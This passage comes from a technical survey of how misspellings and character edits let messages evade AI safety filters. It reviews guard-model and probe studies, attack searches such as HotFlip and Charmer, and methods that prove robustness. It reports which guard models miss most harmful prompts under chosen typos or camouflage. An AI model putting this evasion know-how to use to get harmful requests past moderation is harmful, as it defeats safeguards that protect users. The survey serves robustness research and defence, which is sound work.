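Larger models do not solve the problem either. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the same design at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the average loss over all alterations was 26%, 26% and 22%. Size made a noticeable difference only in the noise category.

Simpler classifiers can also read characters, by counting short runs of letters instead of words, but one substitution can still change most of those runs. Of the four three-letter runs in "casino" ("cas", "asi", "sin" and "ino"), only "ino" survives in "cazino". In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues attacked both word-based and character-based classifiers by replacing characters in tweets with look-alikes, and found that character features did not reliably protect against the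 attack. Against a support vector machine, the attack succeeded for 18% of tweets when the classifier used word features and 28% when it used character features. Against a random forest, the rates were 19% and 13%, respectively.

### Ordinary typos and probes

Some filters read a language model's internal state instead of its output. As the model processes a message, it computes a hidden state for each token at each layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these hidden states. Running a probe adds little computation because the model already computes the hidden states.

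David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested how such probes react to ordinary typing errors. They collected 168,440 messages, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets. Their main probe read the hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the message. They trained it on unaltered messages and tested it on messages with typos, wrong capitals and changed punctuation, mostly near the end. The altered messages averaged 3.33 edits each.

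| Measure | Unaltered messages | Messages with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a 1% false positive rate | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection at a 5% false positive rate | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 99.80% | 99.25% |

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen malicious message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It fell by only 0.55 points, while the share of malicious messages missed at a 1% false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Both can happen because AUC averages detection over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%. Losing 12 points of detection throughout the range from 0 to 1% lowers AUC by just 0.12 points. But a filter on a busy platform has to work in that range, so detection can get much worse in practice even when AUC barely changes.

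David and colleagues set the threshold separately for each condition so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless messages. Even with the threshold adjusted for misspelled text, detection was 12 points lower. The median malicious message's score hardly changed, but the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same few edits can thus have little effect on most messages but let others evade the filter.

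#### Where the typos are

To find out why the probe was so sensitive, the researchers measured how far a typo rotates the hidden state at the affected token. The average rotation in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B was between 43° and 56°, with no steady trend across layers. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so the rotation did not come from splitting the word into more or fewer tokens.

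The disturbance from a typo fell below 15% of its original size after about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end turned the final hidden state by only 4.7°, while the most disruptive one-character change at the very end turned it by 26.4°. For comparison, the final hidden states of two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore most vulnerable to errors near the end of a message.

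Reading more tokens should help, and David and colleagues tested this with the cluster of errors near the end and with a typo in every second word, which is far more than most people make. The table shows the change in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
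| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping the strongest signals | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A probe that averages over the whole message is almost unaffected by a few errors near the end, because most tokens are undisturbed. When typos are spread throughout the message, they affect the whole average, and this probe does worst. Probes that can give some tokens more weight are more robust. A more complex classifier that still used only the last token lost 12.5 points on the clustered errors, so adding complexity without changing which tokens the probe uses did not help.

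The researchers also checked whether the typos changed the meaning of the requests. They compared three models' responses to the original and misspelled prompts, and another language model judged that 94.6% of 594 pairs showed the same understanding of the request.

#### Moving the probe away from the typo

Because the disturbance fades within a few tokens, the probe can avoid most of it by reading later. David and colleagues add a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the message and read the hidden state at its end. The system then discards the added text and answers from the original message. With a probe retrained for this position, detection was 99.3% on unaltered messages and 98.7% with the clustered errors. Retraining the original probe on misspelled messages instead still left a loss of 3.7 points. The extra text added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to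 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

The repair did not reduce the loss from typos on unfamiliar data. The researchers tested this by leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing the probes on it. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless messages, the original probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious messages without typos, at a 1% false positive rate, and the repaired probe detected 47.2%. Typos lowered these rates by 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively. Unfamiliar data reduced detection far more than typos did.

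### Tracing the disturbance through a guard model

A complete guard model reads the message and produces its own verdict. In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced how altered text leads Llama Guard, Meta's series of guard models, to the wrong verdict. The embeddings of the altered texts already differed from those of the originals. When the researchers converted the state at each layer into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", the probabilities for original and altered text were indistinguishable up to layer 27 of 32 and diverged in the last five. With altered text, the model's attention, the weights it gives to different tokens, was also less focused on the important words.

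The late divergence does not mean that the error begins at layer 27. A guard model may form its verdict only in the last layers, so the earlier probabilities would reveal little about the disturbance. Lv and colleagues accordingly place their main correction at the start, just after the embeddings. If x is an embedding, the guard model receives

x̃ = x + γ Δ(x),  with Δ(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Here W₁ compresses the 4,096 numbers of the embedding to 512, σ sets negative values to zero, and W₂ expands the result to the original size. The number γ controls the strength of the correction and starts at about zero, so the guard model initially behaves as it did before. Training then adjusts γ, W₁ and W₂. Smaller additions correct the attention weights in some layers and smooth the hidden states in the first few. Altogether they add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the running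 time.

The researchers trained these additions on 300 original and 300 altered texts, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They tested Llama Guard 3 8B on three datasets with 12 kinds of attack:

| Dataset | Altered text, before | Altered text, after | Unaltered text, before | Unaltered text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
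| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

The values for altered text are averages over the 12 attacks. In a separate test with five of the attacks, correcting only the embeddings gave accuracies of 58% to 72%. Also correcting attention in every fifth layer raised accuracy to 94–98%.

These gains are large, but getting 8% of unaltered texts wrong is a serious drawback. If harmless messages were misclassified at that same rate, the false positive rate would be 8%, which few platforms could accept. The starting accuracy of 100% is probably due in part to the choice of texts, because the researchers used labels on which Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers agreed. The training examples also came from the same three datasets and the same broad families of attack as the test examples. Those attacks added text, replaced words or rewrote sentences. None consisted of ordinary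 typos, so we don't know how much the correction would help against typos.

### Guard models at a fixed level of disturbance

Tests of complete guard models usually alter each message in a preset way and count the errors. They therefore measure how much accuracy the model loses under a fixed alteration, not the smallest edit distance that gets a message past it.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 15 models on 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. For the typo tests, they gave each keyword one missing, extra, replaced or swapped letter. They tested each kind of typo separately and then a mixture. For the camouflage tests, they disguised each keyword more heavily in one of six ways, such as putting spaces between its letters. They also counted how many unsafe prompts a sender could get through by choosing the most effective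 typo variant, or the most effective camouflage, for each prompt.

The table gives results for five of the models. "Mixed typos" are the random mixture, with no choice by the sender.

| Model | Unsafe missed, unaltered | Unsafe missed, mixed typos | Unsafe missed, best typo variant | Unsafe missed, best camouflage | Safe flagged, unaltered | Safe flagged, mixed typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
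| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 2% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 28% | 50% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 8% | 20% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 40% | 48% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

Misspelling seems to have almost no effect on how well IBM's four Granite Guardian models detect unsafe prompts, but it makes them flag many more safe ones. They flagged between 10% and 50% of safe prompts with mixed typos, compared with 1% to 3% of unaltered ones. Under one kind of camouflage, all four flagged more than 90% of safe prompts. Much of their apparent robustness therefore comes from flagging odd spelling itself.

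The other 11 models missed an average of 9% of unaltered unsafe prompts and 23% of those with mixed typos. When the sender could choose among variants of each prompt, the average rose to 42% for typos and 55% for camouflage. A test with random typos can therefore underestimate how often someone who tries several versions will get past the filter, here 23% compared with 42%. The 42% figure comes from only five variants per prompt, and a worst-case search would try many more.

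With only 100 prompts of each kind, a miss rate of 20%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. Bassani and Sanchez don't report how many edits each prompt received. Prompts with more keywords got more typos, a swap counts as two edits under Levenshtein distance, and camouflage usually takes several edits per word. The higher miss rates for camouflage therefore don't establish that it is more effective per edit.

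#### Newer guard models

Many of those models date from 2023 and 2024. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues compared their own HiveTraceGuard-Pro with newer models on Russian requests. They altered each request in eight ways, such as writing it in Latin letters, changing capitals, inserting symbols or rewording it informally. The table shows error rates before and after these changes for five of the 15 models in their main comparison.

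| Model | Harmful missed, unaltered | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, unaltered | Harmless flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 models missed more harmful requests after the alterations, by 6 to 19 percentage points. The other three, all Llama Guard models, missed fewer harmful requests but flagged more harmless ones. Both changes were large for Llama Guard 4, which suggests that it often treats unusual Russian text as unsafe regardless of content.

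The two columns for harmless requests are not directly comparable, because the unaltered set includes thousands of requests that have no altered version and may have been easier to classify. For HiveTraceGuard-Pro, Oblakov and colleagues also report results on just the 450 harmless requests they altered. The false positive rate on these rose from 5.3% to 13.9%, a smaller relative increase than in the table.

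The alterations in this test are also much harder to express in edits than a few typos. Changing capitals adds no edits if the count ignores case, while writing Russian in Latin letters replaces nearly every character. Oblakov and colleagues built the test set themselves and used five of its eight alterations to train their own model, so the model's results may be somewhat inflated. They state that they did not test attackers who adapt to the filter. Like the developers of Bielik Guard, they publish error rates for prepared alterations but no minimum distances.

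#### Unfamiliar wording

A filter that handles typos well can still fail on unfamiliar wording. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public datasets, and 145 were new prompts that mostly placed harmful requests in a professional or research setting. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

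Some of the drops reflect a change in the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a model that allows nearly everything scores much higher on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the published totals imply that it caught only about 22% of harmful public prompts and roughly 20% of harmful new ones, so its drop is mostly due to the smaller share of harmless prompts. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse at catching harmful prompts, from about 90% of the public ones to about a third of the new ones.

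Young suggests that the model's training data may have included public test prompts, but notes that the results can't prove it. The new prompts were also designed to be hard to recognise, which could explain much of the difference. These results don't measure misspelling, but they matter when interpreting a typo test, because a filter may recognise a misspelled public prompt partly because the original was in its training data.

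### How many characters an attack changed

Of these studies, only the one by Juarez and colleagues counts the changes needed to alter a decision. They tested cyberbullying detectors on tweets and on longer comment threads from Instagram and Vine, a former video-sharing platform. Their character-level attack estimates which words matter most to the detector, replaces characters in them with look-alikes, and keeps the changes that lower the detector's confidence most. It stops when the label changes or it has tried all the important words.

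The table gives the share of texts for which the attack succeeded, with the average number of changed characters in brackets. CyberBERT is a language model trained to detect cyberbullying, and the GRU is an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word.

| Detector | Tweets | Instagram threads | Vine threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberBERT | 10% (8.2) | not available | 8% (43.8) |
| GRU | 42% (5.9) | 8% (4.6) | 39% (5.6) |
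| Random forest, word features | 19% (5.3) | 1% (6.3) | 8% (7.7) |

Tweets averaged 13 words and Instagram threads averaged 590. For most detectors the attack succeeded more often on tweets, as expected if other words can make up for the damaged ones. Across the detectors the researchers could attack this way, the success rate on tweets ranged from 7% to 49%.

Juarez and colleagues left one detector out of the character-level results because it used a fixed vocabulary. Every altered word fell outside that vocabulary, so they considered the attack inapplicable. This does not show that the detector is robust, because if a filter ignores words outside its vocabulary, one edit can remove all the evidence a word provides.

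The numbers of changes are at best upper bounds on the minimum number of edits needed to evade the filter. The attack keeps whichever change looks best at each step and never checks whether a different combination would need fewer changes. It uses only substitutions, although insertions or deletions might evade the filter in fewer edits. The published figures also combine attempts to hide bullying with attempts to get harmless posts flagged, and only attempts to hide bullying count as evasion.

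## Searching for the smallest edit that changes a decision

Checking every nearby text is usually feasible at one edit but not at two, because the number of texts grows so fast.

The number of possible edits depends on the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. A text of n characters offers n characters to replace or delete and n + 1 gaps to insert into, or 2n + 1 places in all. With an alphabet of q characters, each place can end up holding any of the q characters or none, so the number of texts within one edit is at most

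(q + 1)(2n + 1)

For "casino" this gives 27 × 13 = 351, slightly more than the exact number of 333.

Each additional edit multiplies the number of texts to check, so the total grows exponentially with k. Two edits give roughly half the square of the one-edit figure, since the order of the edits rarely matters. In the experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the largest one-edit sets contained 33,742 texts for SST-2 and 85,686 for AG-News, so the corresponding two-edit sets would contain about 570 million and 3.7 billion. Their most accurate AG-News classifier was a small network with one convolutional layer, and checking every one-edit change took an average of 29 seconds per text. At that speed, checking every pair of edits would take about four days for a news item of average length.

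Restricting the permitted edits postpones the problem by only an edit or two. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed only substitutions, and gave each character a single possible replacement, a neighbouring key on the keyboard. The number of texts within k substitutions is then the number of ways to choose up to k of the n characters. For the longest texts in their two collections, it grows as follows:

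| Substitutions allowed | Film reviews (SST) | News items (AG-News) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 722 |
| 2 | 21,116 | 260,282 |
| 3 | 1,436,026 | about 62 million (calculated) |

Even with these restrictions, Huang and colleagues could check every possibility only up to three substitutions for the film reviews and two for the news items.

### Random changes

The simplest alternative is to make random edits and see whether the decision changes, but this is an inefficient way to find small edits that matter, because most land on words that hardly affect the decision. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and found that typos in informative words harmed its performance more than typos elsewhere.

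Random changes are better suited to measuring how a classifier copes with a given amount of noise. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, measured this for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on three tasks, including labelling toxic comments. They altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each text. At 80%, respelling words by sound lowered performance by at most 10 percentage points on any task, while inserting symbols lowered it by about 30 points on toxic comments. Their ten kinds of alteration change very different numbers of characters at the same level, as they point out, so the results don't show which kind lowers performance most per edit.

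### Following the gradient

A tester who has access to a classifier's weights can use calculus to pick out promising edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, developed an early method of this kind for classifiers that read single characters. Such a classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the character. Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient gives the rate at which J changes with each number in these lists. Replacing character a with character b at position i turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

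ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x(i, b) − ∂J/∂x(i, a)

For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 60, trying every single-character substitution would take 11,800 runs of the classifier. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The ranking is only approximate, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and replacing a letter is a large one. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" switched a film-review classifier's output from negative to positive. The exhaustive check found this single substitution, which their HotFlip search missed.

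Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG-News with a budget of 10% of the characters in each text. HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about ten in a news item of average length. Random character changes were much less effective. HotFlip requires a gradient for each character, which models that read subword tokens do not provide. With those models, a search can use gradients to find the important tokens, but it has to test the misspellings by running the model.

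### Greedy search

Most search programs alter a text one edit at a time. A greedy search tries many single edits, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and repeats the process on the altered text. If there are 10,000 possible edits at each step, three rounds take about 30,000 runs of the classifier, while trying every set of three edits would take more than 160 billion.

Choosing edits one at a time saves work but can miss the best pair, because the best first edit may not belong to it. Suppose a classifier labels the review "A charming film with a fine cast" as positive, with a margin of 3.0, and the label changes when the margin falls below zero. Edit A changes a letter in "fine", while edits B and C change two different letters in "charming".

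| Edits made | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| A | 1.8 |
| B | 2.4 |
| C | 2.5 |
| A and B | 1.2 |
| A and C | 1.3 |
| B and C | −0.4 |
| A, B and C | −1.6 |

A greedy search starts with A, which lowers the margin most. It then adds B, which brings the margin to 1.2, and finally C, so it reports three edits. But B and C alone are enough to change the decision, because the classifier can still recognise "charming" with either typo but not with both. The greedy search never tries B and C without A because it keeps A once chosen. Its answer of three is a valid upper bound on the true minimum, which is two.

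A beam search reduces this risk by carrying several partial alterations forward. A beam of two would keep both A and B after the first round and find the pair B and C in the second. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a beam of ten worked better than greedy search, especially when they required the classifier to be highly confident in the wrong label. Even a wide beam can miss the best pair, however, because each of its two edits may look useless alone.

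When only one edit is allowed, a greedy search that tries every character at every position is exhaustive. Close agreement with an exhaustive check at one edit is therefore weak evidence that the search works well at three or four edits, where edits can combine.

### How many edits Charmer needed

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests Charmer, a greedy search program, on sentiment, topic and inference tasks. Before each edit, Charmer estimates which positions matter most, then tries every character at only the top 20. On SST-2, where a sentence has 214 possible edit positions on average and the alphabet has 55 characters, this cuts each round from 12,000 runs of the classifier to about 1,300. Charmer stops when the label changes or when it has made 10 edits (20 on AG-News).

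The table compares Charmer with four older methods. One of them, from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), makes the best permitted edit at each step without first narrowing down the positions. Each cell shows the share of texts whose label the search changed, followed in brackets by the average number of edits when it succeeded.

| Search method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, AG-News | Llama 2-Chat 7B, SST-2 |
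|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% (1.47) | 98.51% (3.68) | not tested |
| Charmer, faster version | 100% (1.74) | 95.86% (4.85) | 95.47% (2.55) |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 90.94% (2.22) | 90.02% (6.25) | not tested |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | 81.39% (3.74) | 60.51% (11.75) | 50.82% (5.24) |
| TextBugger (2019) | 68.49% (5.97) | 50.85% (19.79) | 41.89% (8.99) |
| TextFooler (2020), which replaces whole words | 95.16% (17.17) | 78.98% (53.18) | 85.79% (20.91) |

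On SST-2, DeepWordBug needed nearly four edits on average to change BERT's label, and it failed on almost a fifth of the texts. Charmer changed the label of every text with fewer than half as many edits on average. The classifier was the same, so the difference is entirely due to the search, and a tester who used only DeepWordBug would have overestimated BERT's robustness.

Charmer needed an average of 1.47 edits to change BERT's label on SST-2. The true minimum average can't be much lower, because changing a label takes at least one edit. With a budget of one edit, Charmer changed 64% of the labels, so the minimum for those texts is exactly one. The AG-News average of 3.68 could be much further above the true minimum.

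### What the counts depend on

The two BERT results differ partly because the texts differ in length. SST-2 sentences average 106 characters, and AG-News items are more than twice as long. Per 100 characters, the results are close, at about 1.4 edits for SST-2 and 1.5 for AG-News. Two collections are not enough to establish a rule, but length also mattered within each collection when Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked every possible single edit on their small classifiers. The news items that passed averaged 248 characters and the others 221. For film reviews, the averages were 110 and 93.

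Results also depend on the task. In inference tasks, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, and Charmer altered only the second sentence. It changed every label on MNLI, with an average of 1.14 edits, and about 97% of labels on both QNLI and RTE, with averages of 1.94 and 1.55 respectively. Some of the new labels may be correct, because an edit can change the sentence's meaning. In one example, Charmer turned "not able" into "Got able", which removes the negation.

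The result also depends on which edits are allowed. Pruthi and colleagues left the first and last letters of words alone, skipped short words, edited no word twice and used only lower-case letters. Under the same rules, Charmer's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell from 100% to 96.65%, and its average number of edits rose from 1.47 to 1.86. Without the rules, Charmer most often inserted punctuation marks and other symbols.

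Changing Llama 2-Chat's decisions took more edits than changing BERT's on the same film reviews, but this doesn't show that the larger model is more robust. Because running Llama 2-Chat takes a lot of computation, the researchers tested it with only the faster version of Charmer and added a further shortcut for choosing positions. BERT's figure of 1.74 is therefore a closer comparison than 1.47, and the extra shortcut may account for part of the remaining gap.

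All the searches in the table also had access to the classifier's scores after each attempt. Someone who sees only the final decision can't tell which of two failed edits came closer to changing it, so they have much less to guide the next attempt. Limited access makes a search less likely to find the smallest edit, though it doesn't change what that edit is.

A tester without access to a model can try texts altered to fool a different one, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that Charmer's altered texts were considerably less effective against classifiers they weren't made for.

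None of these tasks is safety moderation, and the searches counted any change to a wrong label as a success. The average of 1.47 edits for a film-review classifier is therefore not an estimate for any moderation filter.

### Random loss, worst change found and true worst case

"Robustness to misspelling" often refers to a filter's accuracy after random typos, after the worst typos a search can find, or after the worst typos that exist. These three accuracies can differ greatly. The third is the robust accuracy at k, which follows from the true minimum number of edits that changes the decision for each text.

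In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared how random and chosen typos affected language models' accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In each round, their search sampled typos for influential words and kept the most damaging one. Four random typos did not lower Gemma-7B's accuracy (39.9% before and 40.3% after), while four chosen ones lowered it to 29.8%. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one chosen typo, 35.4% with two, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight.

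No one knows how low these accuracies could go, because checking every combination of four edits is impossible. The search also looked for typos that made the model more likely to apologise that it couldn't answer, rather than to answer wrongly, so it may have missed more damaging ones.

The next table compares one of these results with experiments in which exhaustive checking was possible. "Keyboard slips" are the restricted substitutions that Huang and colleagues allowed.

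| Test | Unaltered | Random typos | Worst typos found | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, 4 typos | 43.7% | 39.2% | 27.1% | unknown |
| Film-review classifier, up to 3 keyboard slips | 79.8% | not reported | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| News classifier, up to 2 keyboard slips | 89.5% | not reported | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Film-review classifier, any 1 edit | 69.95% | not reported | 48.81% | 48.78% |

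The last row comes from Abad Rocamora and colleagues' exhaustive check at one edit, where Charmer missed almost nothing. When up to three keyboard slips were allowed, the film-review classifier labelled 69.5% of the sentences correctly at first but wrongly after some permitted change. HotFlip found such a change for 43.3% of all sentences, so it missed more than a third of the vulnerable ones.

A thorough search will normally find edits that do more damage than random typos, but a weak search may not. Gan and colleagues also tried a version of DeepWordBug that altered the instructions but not the questions. On two other sets of problems, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, less than random typos in the questions did.

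### Newer models

Most research on newer models measures the effect of random noise. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) found that language models can tolerate heavy noise, even when it breaks the text into single-character tokens. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typos that swapped letters lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even though the model reasoned step by step.

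In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used Charmer to search for damaging edits to text given to CLIP, a model that matches text with images and can also sort text by topic. After the worst single edit Charmer found, a standard CLIP model classified only 44.5% of AG-News items correctly.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used DeepWordBug on a classifier built on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT, that predicts which of two long answers people prefer. The search changed 25% of the classifier's predictions. This is well below Charmer's success rates, but the texts and task are different, and DeepWordBug was already a weak search in 2024. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip with random substitutions at the same positions to trace how errors spread inside language models. Both methods replace whole tokens instead of characters.

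None of these newer studies measures the smallest number of edits that gets a blocked message past a current guard model.

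## Proving that no small edit changes a decision

Only a proof can rule out damaging edits that a search has missed. For a keyword filter, the proof follows from the tolerance setting. For a learned filter, it must be based on the filter's weights or on its decisions about many altered copies of the message. Researchers call the proven guarantee a certificate, and the number of edits it covers is the certified radius. A blocked message's minimum evading distance is always larger than this radius.

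### Tracking ranges through the network

Interval bound propagation is a common way to prove that a neural network's decision cannot change. A program runs the network on ranges of values rather than on a single text. For every number in the input, it records the lowest and highest values that the permitted edits can produce. It then calculates the lowest and highest values of every number in the next layer, and so on up to the scores. If the lowest possible margin between the original decision's score and any other score is above zero, no permitted edit changes the decision.

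Suppose one unit of the network computes 2a − b + 1, where a lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and b between 0.2 and 0.3. The lowest possible result combines the lowest a with the highest b, which gives 0.2 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.9. The highest is 0.8 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. Ranges computed this way include every result the edits can produce, but they are often too wide, because the lowest a and the highest b may come from different edits and never occur together.

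The method gives each position in the text its own ranges, so it needs a text of fixed length. Deleting the "a" from "casino" leaves "csino", in which four letters have moved one place and the sixth position is empty, so the ranges for the original six positions no longer apply.

Substitutions are also a problem if any character can replace any other. The edit could fall anywhere, so the ranges at every position have to cover the whole alphabet, and together they include every text of that length. No useful classifier gives all those texts the same label. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoided this in their 2019 study of keyboard slips by starting the ranges later in the network, after pooling, which combines the features from all positions into one list of fixed length. They found the ranges by running the first layers on every text one slip away, and widened the ranges to cover more slips.

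Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted this approach to insertions and deletions, but it worked only for a single edit. Two substitutions in different places change the input by the sum of their separate changes, so stretched ranges still cover them. An insertion moves everything after it, so the changes no longer add up this way. Even for one edit, the method has to run part of the network on every neighbouring text, so it is simpler to check the decisions directly.

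### Limiting what one edit can do to the margin

LipsLev, developed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs only one run of the network per text. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. The usual definition assumes that inputs are numbers, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that Levenshtein distance is a proper metric and can replace numerical distance.

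Let g(x) be the margin for text x, and suppose that one edit can never move the margin by more than G. Then for every other text x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

Since k edits can lower the margin by at most kG, the decision is safe up to

⌊g(x) / G⌋ edits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If g = 2.7 and G = 1, the margin is still at least 1.7 after one edit and at least 0.7 after two, but three edits might bring it to −0.3. The certified radius is therefore 2. (If g/G is a whole number, the last edit could produce an exact tie, which hardly ever happens with real scores.) When there are more than two labels, the program does the calculation for each alternative and keeps the smallest result.

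#### Building G from the layers

The hard part is finding a value of G that holds for every text. A network is a chain of layers, so one can find a limit on how much each layer can increase the distance between two inputs, then multiply the limits. If one layer can at most double the distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can increase it at most sixfold.

Levenshtein distance works only for characters, but after the first layer the text is a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. Between layers, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, an edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and substituting one vector for another adds the length of the difference between them. As with ordinary edit distance, the ERP distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other.

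Their classifier has three parts, each with its own constant:

1. The embedding layer turns each character into a vector. Its constant is the most that one edit can cost, which is either the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and multiplies the vector at each place in the window by a separate matrix. As the window moves, each vector passes through every place in it once. The constant is therefore the sum, over all the matrices, of the most that each can stretch a vector. The layer then sets negative values to zero, which never increases a distance.
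3. The last layer adds up the vectors from all positions and computes a score for each label from a list of weights. For the margin between two labels, the constant is the size of the difference between their weights.

G is the product of these constants. If they are 2, 3 and 0.5, for example, G is 3, and a margin of 2.7 is too small to guarantee anything.

Ordinary training produces much larger values of G. A network trained this way on the SST-2 film reviews was 87.2% accurate but had a G of 129, and LipsLev could not certify any reviews. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by its constant during training. This keeps G at 1 or below, so the network has to learn large margins within that limit. Dividing the scores by 129 after training wouldn't help, because the margins would shrink by the same factor. With their method, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and LipsLev certified 7.2%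 of reviews.

They also tried penalising large values of G instead of fixing the limit. With the strongest penalty, the proof succeeded for 34.1% of reviews, but accuracy was only 57.5%, barely more than the 55.7% a classifier would get by giving every review the same label.

#### How close the proof comes

The AG-News results given earlier used LipsLev as the proof method. The table adds interval bound propagation and the running times, all for the same classifier. These results use ordinary straight-line length (p = 2), one of several ways to measure vectors.

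| Method | What it gives | Robust accuracy, 1 edit | Robust accuracy, 2 edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev | lower bound | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 seconds |
| Interval bound propagation | lower bound | 29.10% | not possible | 32 seconds |
| Exhaustive check | exact value | 62.07% | ran out of time | 29 seconds |
| Charmer (search) | upper bound | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7 seconds |

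At one edit, LipsLev certified about five in eight of the texts that really are robust. Interval bound propagation took longer than the exhaustive check and gave a weaker answer.

Interval bound propagation sometimes outperforms LipsLev. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, it proved up to 61.50% robust accuracy at one edit, while LipsLev proved at most 31.37%. LipsLev's advantages are that it is faster and can prove robustness to more than one edit. On 1,000 real and fake news articles, LipsLev proved a robust accuracy of 88.9% at one edit, 56.3% at three and 4.3% at ten.

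The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary text. The AG-News classifier labeled 74.80% of unaltered items correctly, which is poor for sorting news into four topics. The method also applies only to small convolutional networks. The ones in these tests had a single convolutional layer, and adding layers lowered both the ordinary accuracy and the proved accuracy.

Extending the method to the language models behind most recent filters would be difficult because their tokenisers can turn one edit into several changed tokens, and nobody has yet worked out a Lipschitz constant for that step. The models' attention mechanism also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no fixed limit on how much a change in its input can alter its output.

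### Voting on copies with words deleted

Randomised smoothing does not depend on how the classifier works internally. It builds a new classifier that runs the original one on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to edit distance for malware detection, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text with any number of labels.

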